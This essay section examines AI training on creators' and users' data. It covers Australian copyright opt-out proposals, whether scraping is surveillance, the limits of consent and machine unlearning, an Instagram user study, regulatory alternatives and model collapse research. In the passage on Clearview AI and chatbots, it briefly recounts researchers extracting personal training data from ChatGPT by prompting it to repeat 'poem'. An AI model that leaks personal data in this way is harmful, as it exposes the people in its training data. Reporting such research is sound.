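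Two months later Senator David Pocock, an independent, tabled confidential consultation papers titled "AI on Australian Terms". Information Age describes two options. In the first, an AI company that had made deals with enough rights companies could train on any other Australian material whose owner had not protected it. In the second, the company's agreements with collecting societies and other rights organisations would also cover non-members in the same industry. Under either option, creators who wanted to stay out would have to "digitally protect" their work.

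A novelist who does nothing is currently treated as refusing to let her work be used, but both options would treat her as having agreed. She might get a share of the money under the second option, but under the first, it could all go to larger companies that had negotiated deals. It is also unclear how she would protect a book digitally when pirated copies are on websites she doesn't control.

Michaelia Cash, the opposition's legal affairs spokesperson, called the plan "a text and data mining exception with an opt-out bolted on". She was right about permission, but the exception proposed in 2025 would have required no payment, while these schemes would require some. They also look similar to what MEAA requested in 2024, which was an opt-out with compensation.

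Rights holders abroad also objected. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), whose members include film, music and publishing groups, told Albanese in November that owners can only negotiate a real price if they can refuse. This is a strong argument, because a seller who cannot withhold the goods has to accept whatever the scheme pays. The coalition also claimed that the proposals would breach Australia's trade and copyright treaties, but it acknowledged that the government had released no legislative text, so the claim is hard to judge. On the other side, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, reportedly said the company "isn't ready" to discuss training in Australia while the copyright barriers remain. Dean Ormston, who heads APRA AMCOS, offered to license the music: "Tell us what you need and we'll negotiate a price."

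Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports that on 24 November a parliamentary committee on AI recommended that creators be paid when their work is used to train models. The committee also recommended a mechanism to make this easier to enforce and penalties for companies that don't comply. None of this is law, and the government expects to introduce legislation in early 2027. Any benefit to a novelist whose book has already been used to train an American model will depend on whether the duty to pay applies to companies that sell AI in Australia or only to those that train it there.

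## Whether extraction is the right diagnosis and consent the right remedy

Paying creators would meet one complaint about generative AI, but Floreani's argument is wider. Floreani sees the industry as a continuation of surveillance capitalism and the lack of permission as a large part of what is wrong. Some people who dislike the industry just as much dispute one or both points.

### Is it surveillance capitalism?

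In *Feeding the Machine*, a 2024 book about the workers behind AI, James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant call AI an "extraction machine". It takes in human labour, natural resources and the things people have written and made, and its owners turn these into profit. That is close to Floreani's view. But Muldoon and his co-authors hold that Zuboff's term describes an advertising business, which AI, in their account, is not. The industry can exploit a worker in Uganda who labels images for low pay even if advertisers have no interest in what she buys.

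Zuboff's account depends on what she calls behavioural surplus, the records a platform keeps beyond what it needs to run its service. The photo of the girl on her first day at school is useful to an advertising business because it suggests her mother may soon buy school shoes. For a developer training an image generator, the photo is one of billions and shows roughly what a child in uniform looks like. Removing every name and account from the collection would take away most of what the advertising business sells but very little of what the developer uses.

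The way AI companies make money partly supports Muldoon and his co-authors. OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money from subscriptions and from businesses that pay to use their models. But the difference between AI companies and companies funded by advertising has been shrinking. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and ads it shows them, starting that December in most countries. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026.

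Companies also train on what people type into chatbots. According to Amnesty International's briefing *Violations in the Shell* (2026), OpenAI collects users' prompts and feedback to refine its models. Google's Gemini collects conversation history and location data to personalise the service and improve the AI. Zuboff's term fits Meta's use of chats for advertising almost exactly, but it fits a paid chatbot without ads poorly, even if the company trained it on most of the public web.

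Defenders of scraping can also reply that learning from public text is not watching anyone. A developer doesn't follow people from day to day or keep a file on each of them, and usually has no interest in who they are. Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, two American law professors, nevertheless propose in *The Great Scrape* that the law treat the scraping of personal data as surveillance. They argue that software makes it easy to gather information on a scale nobody could manage by hand. They also note that the US Supreme Court has recognised a privacy interest in cars' location data, even though anyone can see a car on a public road.

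The surveillance label suits Clearview AI, which scraped more than three billion images so that its customers could identify people by their faces. With a chatbot, the data collected is more worrying than the reason for collecting it. A company that keeps the pages it scraped could search them for a name. Amnesty International recounts that in 2023 researchers got ChatGPT to reveal personal data from its training set by telling it to repeat the word "poem". So a developer with no wish to watch anyone may still hold a collection that would be very useful for surveillance.

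"Data extraction" is the safer name for what Floreani objects to, because it covers both the novelist and the girl in the photo and applies whether or not the company sells ads.

### What a person can agree to, and take back

The AI ethicist Giada Pistilli doubts that people's consent would mean much even if companies asked for it first. She argues this in Hugging Face's *I Clicked “I Agree”, But What Am I Really Consenting To?* (2025), a post based on a book chapter she wrote with Bruna Trevelin. Pistilli and Trevelin describe a "scope problem", which is that nobody can foresee how their data will be used. For example, a voice actor might agree to record an audiobook, and an AI trained on the recording might later make a political endorsement in the actor's voice.

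This is a good argument against blanket permission, but a weaker one against permission in general. Patients consent to operations without knowing every possible outcome. Hugging Face itself cites agreements between the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA and two voice companies, which give actors more control over how the companies use their voices. An actor with a union and an identifiable buyer can set limits in advance, but someone with fifteen years of public Facebook posts has no union or identifiable buyer.

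The "temporality problem" is that consent normally includes the right to withdraw it, but a model cannot easily unlearn what it has learned. During training, each example slightly changes a huge number of the model's numerical values, and the size and direction of each change depend on the earlier examples. Without the girl's photo, every later change would have been slightly different. No particular set of values corresponds to her photo, so an engineer cannot remove its influence by finding those values and setting them to zero. The only sure method is to delete the photo from the training data and train again from the beginning, which is extremely expensive for a leading model.

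Researchers have looked for methods that need less computation. In the 2019 paper *Machine Unlearning*, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed splitting the data into portions, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. To remove a record, the developer retrains only the model trained on it. With 20 equal portions, this takes about a twentieth of the work. But each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, which is a serious handicap for systems that get much of their ability from scale.

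A second method keeps the model whole and trains it a little further so that it stops giving certain answers. This takes little computation but may only hide the information. In 2024, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested models trained this way and found that they seemed to retain, on average, 21% of the information meant to be removed. After a routine compression that stores each number less precisely, the figure rose to 83%.

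Withdrawing consent still has some use, because developers replace their models often and a photo they delete today need not go into the next one. But the person has to rely on the developer to leave it out each time, and on nobody else having scraped a copy.

### Twenty Instagram users

For *Surrendering to Powerlesness*, Gómez Ortega, Morales Ornelas and Genç (2025) interviewed 20 Latin American Instagram users about Meta training AI on their posts. Ten lived in the EU and ten in Latin America, and they were aged 21 to 61. Before each interview, a researcher chose examples from the participant's account, such as a selfie, a picture with friends or a photo in which someone else had tagged them. The participant then judged, in up to ten scenarios, how acceptable it would be for Meta to train its AI on each kind of post.

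Sixteen of the 20 participants had known nothing about Meta's new policy. Meta should have notified the ten in Europe, but only three of them were somewhat aware of it, and they had heard about it in the news. Eighteen did not know they could opt out. By the end, 14 had done so, 13 of them during the interview. Meta accepted 12 of those 13 requests. It told the other participant, who lived in the EU, to provide evidence that his personal information had appeared in its AI's responses. Some participants in Latin America could not open the opt-out form, so the researchers filled it in with them from Europe.

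Participants generally accepted the use of landscapes, food, pets and stock phrases such as "congratulations". They objected to the use of recognisable faces, intimate moments and posts they had put work into. They found it unacceptable in every case to use posts showing other people, especially children or people who had died. One woman felt that she could not consent to the use of a family photo on behalf of her mother and grandparents.

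A single choice for a whole account therefore suited hardly anyone. Some people who stayed in because they wanted better AI would have excluded their family pictures, and people who opted out would have let Meta use some of their posts.

The opt-out rate of 14 out of 20 can't be generalized to Instagram users, because the sample was small and Gómez Ortega and colleagues set out to help people exercise their rights by explaining the policy and leading them to the form. The change within the group is more informative. Only one person had opted out unaided, and 13 more did so once somebody had explained the choice. When a company cites a low opt-out rate as a sign that users are content, the rate may mostly reflect how few people have heard of the form.

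Participants would have preferred Meta to ask them beforehand, but some doubted that this would help much. One of the doubters said of privacy policies, "I say OK, I want to use it, next."

### Duties, limits or a ban

In *Two AI Truths and a Lie*, Hartzog (2024) calls consent "illusory, overwhelming, and myopic." Roughly, this means that companies design the choices, people face far too many of them, and each person decides alone about practices that affect everyone. Hartzog also thinks consent can make things worse, because a click gives the company a legal and moral justification for what it wanted to do anyway.

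Hartzog proposes four kinds of rule instead. Duties of loyalty and care would stop companies from using people's data against their interests or exposing them to unreasonable risks, regardless of what those people had clicked. Design rules would hold companies accountable for how they build their tools. Defaults would limit collection to what is necessary, and "data dead ends" would prohibit some collection.

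Hartzog also warns that people get used to each new intrusion, so a law based on what they expect will protect them less and less. This is a problem for Australia's proposed fair and reasonable test, which takes expectations into account. As Meta's training gets more publicity, it becomes harder to say that nobody expects it.

The duty of loyalty suits Meta better than it suits a scraper. Hartzog designed it for companies that people trust with their information, but a blogger hasn't entrusted anything to a developer who copies the blog. For scraping, protection would have to come mostly from the limits on collection.

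The simplest limit would be a total ban on scraping, which Solove and Hartzog oppose in *The Great Scrape*. They point out that search engines and research depend on scraping, and that journalists use it to hold companies and governments to account. They also fear that a ban would break up the web into "walled gardens". Meta and Google would still have their own users' data, while a new competitor would have none.

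They would rather require a legitimate basis for scraping, encourage it where it serves the public interest and restrict harmful or risky uses. They also want websites to protect users' data from scrapers. Many sites now rely on a text file, robots.txt, to ask bots to keep out, but bots can ignore it. The public interest test is the weak point of the proposal, since every AI company will say that a better model meets it.

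Amnesty International went much further in May 2026, calling on states to prohibit "standalone" generative AI systems, such as chatbots and image generators, built on unlawful web scraping. Under human rights law, an interference with privacy must have a clear legal basis and a legitimate aim, and must be necessary and proportionate to that aim. Amnesty argues that bulk scraping fails this test because, like mass surveillance, it collects personal data indiscriminately and without people's knowledge. It considers opt-outs ineffective because they do not cover data that companies have already scraped. It also argues that bulk scraping is not inevitable, because developers can train small language models on narrower, specialised collections.

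It is hard to tell how much this would ban. The briefing defines unlawful scraping as bulk collection "without protection against non-consensual collection of personal data", so a developer with good enough filters could presumably continue scraping. The press release, Amnesty International's *Enormous data pipelines powering major generative AI systems*, omits that condition, and its wording would ban nearly every leading chatbot. OpenAI told Amnesty that it excludes sources that gather large amounts of personal data. Amnesty did not verify this claim and said it did not affect the findings, but it could matter a great deal under the briefing's definition.

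The word "standalone" is also a problem because it excludes a word processor with optional AI features from Amnesty's definition, even if the same model, built with the same scraping, runs a prohibited chatbot. European regulators accept that training on personal data without consent can be lawful, so "unlawful" is Amnesty's reading of human rights law, not a settled finding.

Hartzog's position is the closest to Floreani's support for structural reform. Both would place duties on companies regardless of what people agree to. Floreani's analogy of ticking "I agree" before entering a burning building makes much the same point as Hartzog's attack on consent. Like Digital Rights Watch, Hartzog prefers to limit collection itself. Floreani gives individual rights a larger role than Hartzog does, having also supported rights to object and to erasure. Amnesty's proposed ban goes further than anything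 in Floreani's 2024 essay or the two submissions.

### Does AI need fresh human data?

In a 2023 column, Floreani suggested that AI-made content "could seed its own destruction". On this view, chatbots fill the web with their own text, developers scrape it to train the next models, and quality falls with each round. A year later, Hartzog called the same cycle an "ouroboros of crap", after the mythical snake that eats its own tail.

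The best-known evidence comes from Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who released *The Curse of Recursion* in May 2023 and published a later version in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a new training set, trained the next model on that text and repeated the process. The writing deteriorated, and by the ninth generation a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

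They called this model collapse, and it begins with the loss of rare material. Suppose that one sentence in a thousand contains a certain dialect word, and that a model has learned this frequency perfectly. If it writes a thousand sentences, there is about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that none contains the word. In that case, the next model has no examples of the word to learn from, and later generations cannot recover it. Over many rounds, unusual material disappears and the output becomes more typical, which is close to what Floreani dislikes about AI art.

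The result depends heavily on discarding the human text. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original data in each round, the damage was much smaller. In the 2024 paper *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that language models trained on short children's stories got worse when synthetic text replaced the earlier data, but not when it accumulated alongside the real stories.

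They also analysed a simple statistical model to show why. When new data replaces the old in each round, the errors add up, so the extra error after ten rounds is ten times the error from one. When the data accumulates instead, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the total and adds a hundredth as much error as the first. The extra error then stays below 1.65 times the error from the first round, however many rounds follow, because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... never reaches 1.65.

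Accumulation is the more realistic assumption, since developers can keep their old collections, but synthetic text can still do harm. In *Strong Model Collapse*, also from 2024, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found in simplified models that even 1% synthetic data could stop performance from improving as the training set grew.

Developers can also choose which synthetic data to use. For example, they can have a model attempt thousands of mathematics or programming problems, check the answers by computer and train only on the correct ones. The checks add information that the model did not supply, so the model can improve by training on its own correct answers. This method does not extend to writing such as memoirs, which a computer cannot check in the same way.

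AI text has spread across the web since Floreani's column, yet models have become far more capable and were still improving in November 2026. Floreani hedged the suggestion with "could", but it has so far failed as a forecast about the industry. The usual benchmarks mostly measure whether a model answers correctly, so they don't show whether its writing and pictures are becoming less varied.

The ethical claim does not depend on the forecast, because how good a company's later models turn out to be does not affect whether it should have asked before using the girl's photo. Synthetic data does not remove the question either, because a model that generates training text for later models was itself first trained on material produced by people.

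The failed forecast does weaken the case for "opt-out strikes", which Gómez Ortega and colleagues suggest as a way for users to put pressure on companies by withdrawing their data. If developers can keep improving their models with existing datasets and machine-generated data that has been checked, losing users' new data will hurt them less. Users would then have to rely more on legislators than on withholding data.
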